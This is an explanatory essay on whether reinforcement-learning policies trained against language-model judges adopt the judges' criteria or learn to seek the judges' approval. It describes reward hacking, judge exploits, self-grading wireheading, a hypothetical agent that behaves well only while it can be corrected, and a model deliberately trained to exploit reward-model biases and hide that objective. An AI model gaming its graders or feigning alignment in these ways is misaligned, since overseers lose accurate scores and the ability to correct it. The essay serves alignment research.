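# Whether a policy trained against a language-model judge internalizes the judge's criteria as goals

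## Language-model judges, the agents they train, and what it means to have a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by giving each of its attempts a numerical score and adjusting the system so that higher-scoring kinds of attempts become more common. The score is called the reward, and the system being trained is called the policy. In a chatbot, the policy is the network that writes the answers, and in a robot or a game-playing agent, it is the network that picks the next movement.

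For a long time, the reward mostly came from something simple, such as the points in a game or a rule that a programmer had written. Many tasks have no such reward. No formula rates a summary or a piece of medical advice, and commercial video games seldom expose the internal state that a program would need to check whether the player had lit a campfire. People can rate these things, but they are slow and must be paid. Developers therefore began to give the rating to a model, called the judge. The judge is a language model or, for behaviour that has to be seen, a vision-language model, which takes in images or video as well as text. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to work by Bai and colleagues in 2022, and estimates that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

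Thousands of rated attempts change a policy, but it is not obvious how. The policy may come to pursue what the judge is instructed to reward. It may come to pursue the judge's approval, including approval given by mistake. Or it may pick up habits that happened to score well, with no single aim behind them.

### How a reward changes a policy

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces policy gradients, the usual family of methods, to a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change to the network's parameters that would make a given action more likely, and the number is how good the action was. The action becomes more likely in similar situations if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Most methods measure the number against the average of the policy's attempts, so an attempt becomes more likely only if it was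 better than that average.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method for language models, the policy answers the same question several times and the judge rates every answer. Answers rated above the group's average become more likely, and those rated below it become less likely. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of how well different judges serve in training, gives an example of eight answers: six rated 0.8, one rated 0.6 and one rated 0. The average is 0.675, so the six answers at 0.8 become more likely and the other two become less likely, even though 0.6 is a fairly good rating. If all eight had scored 0.8, the group would have provided no training signal.

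The reward is used to update the policy's parameters between attempts, and the policy doesn't receive it as input the way it receives a question or a camera image. The update also has no term for why the policy did what it did. GRPO and related methods usually give every word of an answer the same credit, so when an answer scores well, training reinforces a correct argument and a boast at the end of it equally. Over many samples, much of this accidental credit averages out, but only if boasts appear as often in bad answers as in good ones and don't affect the judge's score.

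### Three ways for a model to supply the reward

The most direct way to use a language model as a judge is to prompt an existing one to score every attempt. Lee and colleagues did this with PaLM 2, a Google language model. Their prompt explained how to rate a text and asked for a score from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, and rescaled the result to run from -1 to 1. Other developers have the judge check one criterion at a time. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge reads the question, the policy's answer and one criterion from a prepared list, then outputs True or False. A True earns the weight that the list gives that criterion. Judges can also score video. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) used Google's Gemini model to score recordings of an agent playing 3D games with keyboard and mouse. Gemini scored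 each recording from 0 to 100 by a rubric that covered finishing the task and not wandering about, with 50 as the threshold for success. The agent then trained on its own scored play.

A second arrangement distils the language model's preferences into a separate reward function beforehand. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used NetHack, a dungeon game that prints a short message on perhaps one screen in seven. They showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which picked the better one or declined to choose. A small network then learned to assign each message a number that reproduced those choices, and the agent trained against that network alone. An imitation of the judge therefore shapes the policy, and the imitation can have errors of its own. Lee and colleagues point out that a reward function fitted to the policy's early output can also become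 outdated, because it later has to rate output unlike anything it learned from.

The remaining option is to fine-tune a language model to judge. The model still reads the material and reasons in words before it gives a score. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses reinforcement learning twice, first to train the judge and then to train the policy with the judge's scores. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the standard recipe shows the judge two answers and rewards it when its final choice matches a reference label. This gives the judge no direct guidance on which considerations to weigh, or how heavily, so it may apply standards that nobody wrote down. As with the policy, one can ask whether the judge learned the intended standard or something that coincided with it on the training examples.

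None of these arrangements by itself gives the policy access to the judge or the judge's prompt. The agent in *SIMA 2* receives video frames, its instructions and its own earlier reasoning and replies, while the rubric goes to Gemini. The NetHack agent receives the same game messages that Llama 2 compared, but not Llama 2's prompt or preferences. A policy can still learn a lot about its judge. Every update carries some information about what scores well, a developer may include the rubric in the policy's instructions, and a policy that began as a general language model was probably trained on text about automated grading. In one of the experiments by Lee and colleagues, on helpful dialogue, the judge and the untrained policy were the same model. Such a policy starts with the judge's knowledge and leanings, even though it has never been given the grading prompt.

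### Intention, criteria, verdict, reward

"What the judge rewards" can refer to the designer's intention, the written criteria, the judge's verdict or the reward number. In an invented example, a household robot is trained to clear a table. The designer's intention is that the table ends up empty and the crockery ends up whole, somewhere a person would look for it. The criteria are in the prompt, which tells a vision-language model to answer yes if the robot has emptied the table and stored everything safely. The verdict is the model's yes or no, based on one image from a fixed camera at the end of each attempt. To get the reward number, the training code turns a yes into 1 and a no into 0, then subtracts a little for every second the robot took. Only this number is used to update the robot's policy.

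A gap can open at each step. The prompt does not exempt a birthday cake that the family has just set out, so the criteria already leave out part of the intention. Developers can narrow this gap by testing. The SIMA Team, for example, developed its rubric by calibrating Gemini's scores against human preferences on a small set of recordings.

When a verdict doesn't match the criteria, the fault is in the judge. This judge answers yes to a picture of a bare table, which doesn't show whether the plates are safe. Language-model judges make similar mistakes. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on factual questions in which a grade of "correct" earned 1 and any other grade earned 0, and warns that a weaker judge may pass a wrong answer because it is very long. A blind spot of the judge is a kind of behaviour that fails the criteria but still scores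 highly.

The last gap, between the judge's verdict and the reward, is often deliberate. Klissarov and colleagues set low scores to zero and divided the rest by a factor that grew each time the same message reappeared in a game, to keep the agent from endlessly repeating one high-scoring event. This reduced the reward for a repeated message without changing the learned preference for it. Many language-model developers also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which doesn't depend on any judge's opinion.

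Work on reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns high reward without doing the intended task, tends to merge the first two of these four. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write the judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases, and noise. They define hacking as occurring when training raises the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. This suits their purpose, but "true quality" here means success at the underlying task. A policy that has taken on the criteria in a badly worded prompt can satisfy them exactly and still fail at the task the designer intended.

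Their definition rightly leaves out motive, because exploiting a blind spot is a behaviour. One failure that Wang and colleagues collect from earlier systems is self-praise, where an answer includes praise of itself and gets higher marks for it. A policy might produce such answers because it represents a judge who will be impressed. It might equally produce the same transcripts because answers ending in self-praise happened to score above average, and each update made such endings a bit more frequent.

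### Goals show when conditions change

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. In their example, people designed a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap itself does not optimize for anything. A trained network could be like the cap, or it could search over possible actions and compare them by an internal standard, which may differ from the one used in training. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors or for the red objects, and we cannot tell which from its training record.

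They also distinguish two ways a training objective can get into a network. The network may internalize the objective and pursue it, or it may only model the objective as a fact about its surroundings that is useful to know while it pursues something else. A policy that has only modelled the judge's criteria can still recite and apply them perfectly.

For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, and behaviour does not settle it. That structure is hard to read in a large network, so a definition that experiments can use has to rest on conduct. A policy has internalized its judge's criteria if the criteria themselves guide its behaviour, so that it goes on following them where criteria, verdict and habit come apart. A policy is reward-seeking if it represents what scores it and lets its beliefs about what earns reward guide its behaviour.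 If neither description fits, and the conduct breaks down into separate habits that different contexts set off, the policy is a heuristic bundle. (More formal measures of goal-directedness exist, but the argument can start without them.)

All these descriptions can fit the same training record. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris compare predictions that an AI will pursue reward, carry a patchwork of context-dependent patterns, or hold some nearly arbitrary long-term goal. They point out that each prediction has the same justification, which is that an AI of that kind would behave in ways that training favours. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concludes that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment.

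Defining goals by behavior has a known weakness, because an agent can act as if it has one goal in order to serve another. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent on a small grid that training rewards for reaching corner A, while its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will play five rounds, and it knows that its trainers can correct it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B immediately, the correction makes it go to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. This is a thought experiment, and it assumes the agent knows a great deal. Still, it shows that changing the policy's surroundings may not be enough to test for a goal. A test should also vary what the policy believes about whether and how it is being scored.

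### Three robots and one table

In the robot example, suppose a shelf stands against the left edge of the table, level with the top and just outside the camera's frame, while the floor on the other sides is in the frame. The quickest way to finish is to slide everything left onto the shelf, and three differently built policies all do this. The first aims to clear the table and store its contents safely, and the shelf is the nearest safe place. The second aims to get a yes from the judge, and the shelf is the nearest place out of the frame. The third has no aim that concerns tables or judges and simply pushes objects left. All three make the same movements and receive the same reward, including the same deduction for time.

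Now change one thing at a time, and suppose that each robot can see the camera and read messages.

| Policy | The shelf is gone | The camera covers only the left half of the table | A message reports that the judge now answers yes to objects stacked on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at a cleared table | Carries everything to the kitchen counter | Clears the whole table | Clears the table |
| Aims at a yes | Drops everything on the floor where the shelf stood | Clears the left half and leaves the rest | Stacks the objects on the table |
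| Pushes objects left | Pushes everything onto the same patch of floor | Pushes everything onto the shelf | Pushes everything onto the shelf |

Telling all three policies apart requires removing the shelf and either moving the camera or sending the message. With the shelf gone, the approval-seeking policy and the habitual one make the same mess. When the camera moves or the message arrives, the habitual policy leaves the table as clear as the sincere one does, so an experimenter who ran only those tests could mistake a habit for a sincere aim.

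The message needs careful wording, because if it sounds like a new order from the household, a robot that cares about the criteria might reasonably obey it. A null result is also hard to interpret, since a policy that aims at a yes but doesn't believe the message, or doesn't understand what the camera is for, will clear the table and look like the first robot. Real policies may also clear cups for one reason and plates for another, in which case the test result should be reported as a frequency.

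More varied training would give some of these policies different rewards. If the designer had moved the shelf and the camera around from the start, pushing the plates left would sometimes have left them in plain view, and a policy with that habit would have lost reward. The policy that aims for a yes from the judge would not have lost any. Whenever the camera missed half the table, that policy would have received the same verdict as the robot that cleared the whole table, and a slightly higher reward for finishing sooner.

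## The case that the policy takes on the judge's criteria

The three robots had their aims built in, whereas a real policy starts with whatever dispositions it acquired in earlier training. On the optimistic view, a language model's starting dispositions are very close to what its trainers want. Developers write the judge's criteria in ordinary language, and the policy has already learned from an enormous amount of it. Training then only has to get the policy to act on a standard it already understands.

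It is hard to find anyone who fully holds this view. Developers who train on written principles mostly make the weaker claim that behaviour improves. The best-known theorists who expect training to shape values reliably don't believe that networks have goals in the sense the view requires. Still, most of the argument for it comes from these two groups.

### Written principles as training goals

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless chatbot at Anthropic without any human labels for harm. They hoped to make training more transparent by "literally encoding the training goals in a simple list of natural language instructions", since a short list of principles is far easier to understand than tens of thousands of human ratings. One principle tells the judge to pick the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

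The model first answered provocative requests, then criticised its answers using a randomly drawn principle and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the better one in each pair, again using a randomly drawn principle. The researchers trained a preference model on about 183,000 of these choices and 135,000 human choices about helpfulness, and this preference model supplied the reward.

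Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies less harmful than policies trained on human labels for harm. The new policies were also almost never evasive, whereas the older ones often refused to discuss a sensitive subject at all. Bai and colleagues trace the older habit to their human raters, who had rewarded evasive answers. (The crowdworkers in the new comparison had instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless, which counted against the older policies.)

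With too much training, the policies became harsh or added "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative requests. Bai and colleagues found that rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though they didn't measure the effect. This modestly supports the view that a policy takes on the judge's criteria, because changing the principles seemed to change the behaviour. But the principles affected the policy only through the judge's choices, so a policy that sought the judge's approval would have changed too.

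Later developers kept the written standard, and much recent work gives the judge a separate checklist, or rubric, for every question.

### Concepts from pretraining

A handful of principles contains very little information, so it can only guide a model that already has some idea of what "polite" and "ethical" mean. Bai and colleagues tested whether judges have such concepts. Language models picked the better answer in well over 90 percent of 221 test pairs, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones. A policy that starts as the same kind of model as the judge should have the same concepts.

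Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, makes a broader version of the point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He says that pretraining on human data produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now". The same article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who writes that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining. Amodei's claim is stronger because it is about motivations, and a policy can understand a standard without internalizing it.

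Pretraining can also keep a policy from taking on the judge's criteria. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which language models resisted further training and drifted back to tendencies learned earlier. If that holds generally, a policy should easily take on criteria that agree with its pretraining, but may not take on an unusual rule specific to the judge.

### Why training might find the intended rule

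Many different networks could earn the same reward in training, so we need to explain why training would produce one that follows the criteria. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope offer part of an explanation in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a reply to the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith had argued that we should expect a network to feign good behaviour in training, because far more goals would lead it to do that than to behave well sincerely.

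Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. For example, a network can learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. The functions that fit those examples but fail on other sums vastly outnumber the functions that can add, yet the network generalizes to new sums. In another experiment, researchers deliberately made networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training still reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new data, even though these bad networks were close to the ones it finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want".

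Pope and Belrose made a related argument in an earlier essay, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). They argued that parents can shape a child only from the outside, with crude rewards and punishments, yet most people still "assimilate the values of their culture pretty well". Developers should do better, on this argument, because they can adjust a network's parameters directly.

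If this is right, a policy rewarded for accurate answers should learn to be accurate rather than follow one of the many odd rules that happen to agree with accuracy on the training questions. But Belrose and Pope would say that the network "learns a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics", not that it contains a goal. In their view, people may or may not find it useful to sum up these heuristics as a goal. They think a system that behaves correctly in every situation it is likely to meet is, for practical purposes, aimed at the right thing. However, the situations in which a judge's verdicts differ from its criteria may be unlikely ones.

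A bigger problem with the addition analogy is that the adding network learned from correct sums. A judge with a blind spot is more like an answer key that gives the wrong total whenever a sum ends in 7. A network that generalizes well from that key will learn the mistake and apply it to new sums. Sam Marks makes this objection in a comment under Byrnes's post, writing that if the reward systematically favours looking good to evaluators over being good, "then good priors won't save us".

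### Is "be accurate" the simplest thing to learn?

A defender can reply that real judges' mistakes don't follow such a simple pattern. Suppose a judge overrates long answers about history, misses sign errors in algebra and accepts invented citations in medicine. A policy would have to learn a separate trick to exploit each of these errors, while the single rule "be accurate" earns nearly all of the reward. If training tends to find simple solutions, the policy should learn that rule well before it learns all the tricks.

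I think the comparison leaves out the main rival, which is "write what the judge will accept".

That is also a single rule, and following it earns all of the reward. Marks imagines a model that knows its trainers press a thumbs-up button when they are happy. Throughout training, "the human was happy" and "the button was pressed" always occurred together, and he suspects that both are "similarly simple to an AI with a rich enough world model". A policy could also learn the honest rule with one exception that earns more reward, such as praising its own answer after answering accurately. That rule is hardly more complicated than the honest one.

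Belrose and Pope distrust simplicity arguments, though the ones they attack are arguments for scheming. "Simple" might mean that a rule has a short description, but how short depends on the language used to describe it. It might instead mean whatever neural networks tend to learn, which has to be measured. The same objection applies to simplicity arguments for outcomes we would welcome.

### What a mostly correct judge rewards

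Another argument, which assumes nothing about simplicity, is that a judge's errors can weaken the push towards right answers without changing its direction. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, and the policy is right half the time. If accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.5. Relative to that average, a right answer earns +0.4 on average and a wrong one -0.4. A perfect judge would give +0.5 and -0.5, so the errors weaken the push by a fifth.

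*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model. The policy solved integrals while a fixed copy of the same model judged the solutions without an answer key. The judge wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions about 10 percent of the time, but the policy's accuracy, measured by a formal checker, still went up.

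The argument depends on the judge's errors being spread across different kinds of wrong answers. With the same numbers, the judge could instead always accept one kind, which makes up a tenth of the wrong answers, and reject the rest. The false-positive rate over all wrong answers would still be 10 percent and the average reward would still be 0.5, but a wrong answer of the accepted kind would earn +0.5, more than a right answer earns.

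Something like this seems to have happened when Simonds and colleagues trained a policy on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They tried four judge prompts that varied in how explicit they were. At first the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every prompt. Later the policy found wrong answers that got past the judge under three of the prompts, and the judge's scores diverged from the true scores. Under the most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20 percent, similar to its improvement with a formal checker. The task and the models were the same throughout, so an available exploit was enough to overcome any tendency the policy had to learn the plain rule of the game.

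A stronger judge may leave fewer exploits to find. Simonds and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge a stronger version of the policy on problems from a university integration contest. The policy's score rose from 50 to 67 percent, although GPT-4o could solve only 42 percent of the problems itself. The researchers report that GPT-4o resisted the kinds of manipulation that fooled smaller judges, however its prompt was worded. They offer this as an observation, without error rates, and leave open whether models will improve at exploiting judges faster than judges improve at detecting exploits. A judge that is hard to fool also makes it harder to tell whether the policy aims to meet the criteria or to get a favorable verdict, because the two seldom differ in training.

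### Rubrics and transfer

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make the judge more dependable by splitting its task into parts. A language model wrote a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria for each of about 100,000 questions drawn from scientific and technical documents. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question. The judge, a fixed GPT-OSS-20B, also received the rubric and the source passage. It awarded points for each criterion, and the reward was the share of available points the answer earned.

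If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel out. With five equally weighted criteria, the variance of the error in the total is a fifth of that for one criterion. Bhattarai and colleagues note that systematic errors don't cancel. The hidden rubrics also support the optimistic case, because the policy can't memorize a standard that changes with every question. It has to learn something that scores well across thousands of rubrics, which the researchers hoped would be precision and careful justification. Exploiting the judge's quirks could also score well, though. Every criterion came with a list of expected keywords, for example, so a policy might raise its score by scattering technical terms.

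The trained policy did better on new rubrics and on four outside tests:

| Test | Scored by | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions with rubrics | The training judge | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Known answers | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Known answers | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (advanced science) | Known answers | 25.2% | 33.9% |
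| GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA) | Known answers | 24.2% | 32.3% |

A model given ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents scored 41.8 percent on the rubric questions. The outside tests are better evidence, because a policy can't raise a score based on known answers by flattering the judge. But GPQA questions have four options, so the untrained policy did no better than guessing, and it may have gained partly by learning to answer in the expected form. The researchers didn't report outside scores for the fine-tuned model, so the gains may also come partly from extra practice with science questions. They did only one training run.

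The larger gap is that Bhattarai and colleagues have not measured whether people, or a different judge, agree with the scores. They acknowledge that the rubric result "does not by itself rule out judge-specific reward hacking". Even a result that ruled this out would show that the policy had become more capable, not that it follows the rubric when it could do less without penalty.

Rubrics can also fail when the judge applies them perfectly. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. In their method, one language model looks for bad answers that satisfy a rubric, and another rewrites the rubric to catch them. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Better criteria evidently lead to better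 behaviour, but they also change the judge's verdicts, so the result can't show whether the policy follows the criteria or the verdicts.

### A result that would favour this view

Rising scores from the training judge are consistent with all three accounts of the policy. An experiment can favour internalization only if it tests for a mistake that the judge is known to accept and the policy can make.

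Suppose a judge of science answers reliably accepts invented measurements if the units look plausible, although its criteria call for accuracy. After training a policy against this judge, researchers could ask it for measurements it doesn't know and tell it truthfully that the grader can't check them. A policy that aims at approval should invent a number, while one that has taken on the criteria should admit that it doesn't know. Since a habit of admitting ignorance would produce the same answer, the researchers should also try an unfamiliar task where accuracy calls for different actions, such as correcting someone else's report. If the policy stayed accurate there too, and the original model had not done so before training, that would be real evidence that the policy had taken on the judge's criteria. Scoring the same answers with a second judge is easier, but it can only reveal errors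 that the two judges don't share.

### Policies that start from random weights

Much of the case depends on what the policy learned before it was trained against the judge. A small network with random starting weights has no concept of accuracy or safety, and it does not receive the judge's prompt. It has to learn any such concept from its observations and the judge's scores, and a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information.

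Training may favour a rule that exploits the judge's blind spot because that rule is simpler. To follow "store the plates safely", the table-clearing robot has to know that plates break and that people will want them later, whereas "leave no objects in the picture" requires only a patch of the camera image. A network trained from scratch would probably learn the rule about the picture first, and the judge would accept it.

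Byrnes similarly criticizes Belrose and Pope's optimism. He thinks most of a language model's inclinations come from pretraining, and that they would need a new argument for agents trained in a substantially different way. Belrose answers in the comments that the case holds for any system whose developers optimize its internals directly. Direct access gives developers a precise way to change the network, but which change they make still depends on the reward.

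Among the agents trained on games, SIMA 2 is built on Gemini and starts with its concepts, while the NetHack agent in *Motif* learned its policy from scratch. Klissarov and colleagues nevertheless describe the NetHack agent's play as mostly human-like, which must come more from the reward than from any concepts the policy had before training.

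## The case that the policy aims at the judge's approval and exploits its blind spots

The NetHack agent never received the standard that Llama 2 applied, only rewards modelled on Llama 2's choices. Most policies are in a similar position, because the criteria affect their training only through the judge's verdicts. On the pessimistic view, if the reward depends on the verdict, training should favour a policy that aims for a favourable verdict.

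When the judge's verdict agrees with the criteria, a policy gets the same reward for aiming at either, but it gets more for aiming at the verdict when they differ. A policy that can predict the verdict therefore never loses reward by aiming at it, and gains reward whenever it can exploit a blind spot.

Suppose a judge of science answers gives 1 point for every right answer and 0 for an admission of ignorance, but accepts 80 percent of invented measurements as right. A policy faces 100 questions and can answer 70 correctly. If it follows the criteria, it admits ignorance on the other 30 and earns 70 points. If it aims at the judge's approval, it invents answers to those 30 and earns 94 points on average. The extra 24 points come entirely from the judge's blind spot, since the policy gives the same 70 right answers in both cases.

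The extreme case is a policy that grades its own answers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a policy that outputs an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, which becomes its reward. Once the policy has learned this, it can get more reward by always outputting 1, even for nonsense, than by grading imperfect answers honestly. The paper's experiments did find inflated grades. An outside judge usually has much smaller blind spots, so exploiting them gives the policy a smaller advantage, but still an advantage.

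### One aim for every task

Developers train the same language model on programming, mathematics and conversation, often with a different judge for each. The judges' standards have little in common, but the model earns reward in every domain by winning the judge's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call tracking the judge's preferences "a general strategy that scores well across many environments". They expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover and rely on this strategy.

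On this less comfortable reading, the policy that Bhattarai and colleagues trained with hidden rubrics may have learned to guess what a judge will want from a given question.

An approval-seeking policy would also be hard to correct. More varied training may not help, as with the robot that aims at a yes, and Højmark and colleagues expect the same of reward-seeking policies in general. If developers close a blind spot, the policy only has to update its belief about what the judge accepts.

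All of this concerns how well an approval-seeking policy would score if training produced one. Whether training does produce one is a separate matter.

### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model treats a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are pieces of computation that influence the policy's actions. Several patterns can influence the same action. A pattern gains influence over later behaviour when it contributes to actions that score above average, and loses influence when it contributes to actions that score below average.

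Some patterns are X-seekers, meaning they push the policy towards whatever actions they predict will bring about an outcome X. For the table-clearing robot, X could be a cleared table or a yes from the judge. A pattern that just makes the robot push objects left isn't an X-seeker, because it doesn't predict outcomes.

To find out which X-seekers training favours, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of what causes what. For the robot it is roughly a chain:

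movements → state of the table → camera image → verdict → reward → update → influence on the deployed robot

Actions that bring about X also tend to bring about whatever X leads to. If X leads to more influence for the pattern that recommended those actions, training selects for patterns that seek X.

It also matters how close the thing a pattern seeks is to the reward. A pattern that seeks a cleared table can succeed and still get a no from the judge, perhaps because a shadow looks like a plate. It also misses any yes the robot could have gotten without clearing anything. A pattern that seeks a yes avoids both losses, but it may waste time and incur the deduction for every second. A pattern that seeks the reward itself avoids wasting time as well.

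Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay that builds on the model, identifies three families of motivation that can all produce nearly the highest-scoring behaviour. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment or something just before it on the chain, such as reward. Schemers want something that influence in deployment would later let them achieve. Kludges are mixtures of motives from further back on the chain that happen to produce that behaviour when combined. Since scores can't separate these families, which one emerges depends on the other biases of training.

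Training may favour simple motives. A single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced in more circumstances than a motive tied to one kind of task, which would favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges of narrower motives. But a schemer also has to reason about why it is seeking reward and when to stop. Training never uses the reasoning about when to stop, so that reasoning may atrophy and leave a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research still considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

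On the robot's chain, meeting the criteria comes before the verdict. A policy that pursues the criteria can match the highest-scoring behaviour only if it can't reach any of the judge's blind spots, or if developers change what obedience requires. In inoculation prompting, developers make this change by telling the policy during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable, so it can do so and still be obedient. They hope it will stop once they withdraw the permission.

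### Reward-seekers and their relatives

The classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode, usually the current training attempt. Redwood Research uses the term loosely enough to include both an AI that wants a high score from the judge and one that wants to perform well "according to the training criteria". These two behave differently when the judge has a blind spot, so an argument that training produces reward-seekers in this loose sense does not show that it produces AIs that seek the judge's approval.

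Other fitness-seekers have a narrower or a longer view. In basic policy-gradient training, the credit for an action at time t is its return:

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. A pattern might aim only for a high return on the action it is now influencing. If the judge gives a single score at the end, as is standard for language models, this pattern behaves just like a reward-seeker. The two can behave differently if developers score individual steps or limit how far one update can change the probability of an action.

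An influence-seeker wants to be the pattern that training selects and developers deploy, and it will give up reward for that. Redwood Research proposes distinguishing influence-seekers from reward-seekers with an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control of its own training inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows the developers may then refuse to deploy it, while an influence-seeker should decline the offer. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and developers who keep removing the reward-seekers it exposes may end up with influence-seekers.

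The essay also mentions a less sinister possibility, in which an AI thinks of itself as a helpful assistant, but training has distorted its idea of what users want to match whatever earns reward. Such an AI would behave much like a reward-seeker, but might improve if someone convinced it that users wanted something else.

### A toy model of how reward-seeking could spread

A rare pattern has to spread while the policy's ordinary skills are improving too. A toy model of reinforcement learning describes this race. It sorts attempts at a task into those where the policy reasons about what will earn reward and those where it relies on habits specific to the task. Let p be the share of reward-seeking attempts, s their average reward, and h the average reward of the habitual attempts. The expected reward is then:

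p·s + (1 − p)·h

Training changes p, s and h in whichever direction raises this total. Each is a sigmoid function of an underlying number, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the underlying number. The derivative of the total with respect to each underlying number gives the push on that number. The right-hand column assumes that the policy reasons about reward in 1 percent of attempts and that these attempts earn 0.6 on average, compared with 0.4 for the rest.

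| Quantity | Push from training | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reward-seeking attempts (p) | p(1 − p)(s − h) | 0.002 |
| Reward when seeking reward (s) | p·s(1 − s) | 0.0024 |
| Reward from habits (h) | (1 − p)·h(1 − h) | 0.24 |

If all three are equally easy to learn, training pushes the habits about 120 times as hard as it pushes p, the share of reward-seeking attempts. The habits soon earn as much reward as reward-seeking does, and training then stops raising p. On a single task, reward-seeking this rare at the start needs a much larger advantage, or much faster learning, to win out over the habits.

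Training on many tasks can let reward-seeking take over before the habits catch up. If reasoning about reward carries over fully from each task to all the others, and habits don't carry over at all, the pushes on p from different tasks add up. With 200 tasks like this one, the starting push on p is about 0.4, while the push on the habits for each task is still 0.24. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it needs to take over. Simulations with up to 10,000 unequal tasks showed the same pattern, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and carried over at least as well as the habits did.

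These numbers don't come from a real training run, and the model behind them makes strong assumptions. Attempts may not divide neatly into two kinds, and what a policy learns on different tasks may not simply add up. The model also keeps the two kinds of skill separate, but a policy that reasons about its judge still has to be able to write the program or solve the equation. If reward-seeking attempts could benefit from the habits too, reward-seeking would win more easily.

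A bigger limitation for this debate is that the equations aren't specific to reward. If "reasons about what will earn reward" were replaced with "works out what the criteria require", that pattern would also beat the habits on enough tasks. The toy model can explain why a general aim might beat the habits, but it favours approval over the criteria only when combined with the earlier argument that approval-seeking earns more reward wherever the policy can reach a blind spot.

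### A model taught about judges' biases

Researchers can more easily settle whether a language model can have such an aim at all, because they can try to build one that does. Marks and colleagues did so in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), then had four teams try to discover the model's objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues describe the procedure and repeat a version of it on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

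Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models, the learned scoring functions that often serve as judges. According to the documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and penalize health advice that sends people to a doctor. *Diff Mining* (2026), a later paper on detecting what fine-tuning has taught a model, makes clear that these were false beliefs planted in the model. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on most of the biases, leaving some out, and finally to conceal what it was doing.

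The model also began to act on biases that had not been rewarded in training. It had read in documents that reward models rate a poem higher if it ends with an extra rhyme about the poem itself, and it started adding such rhymes. When asked for a list of top law schools, it sometimes ended by advising the user to call emergency services if they ever witnessed a crime. Learning a specific habit, such as putting chocolate in soup, would not explain either behavior. The model seems to have connected what it had read about reward models with what its training rewarded.

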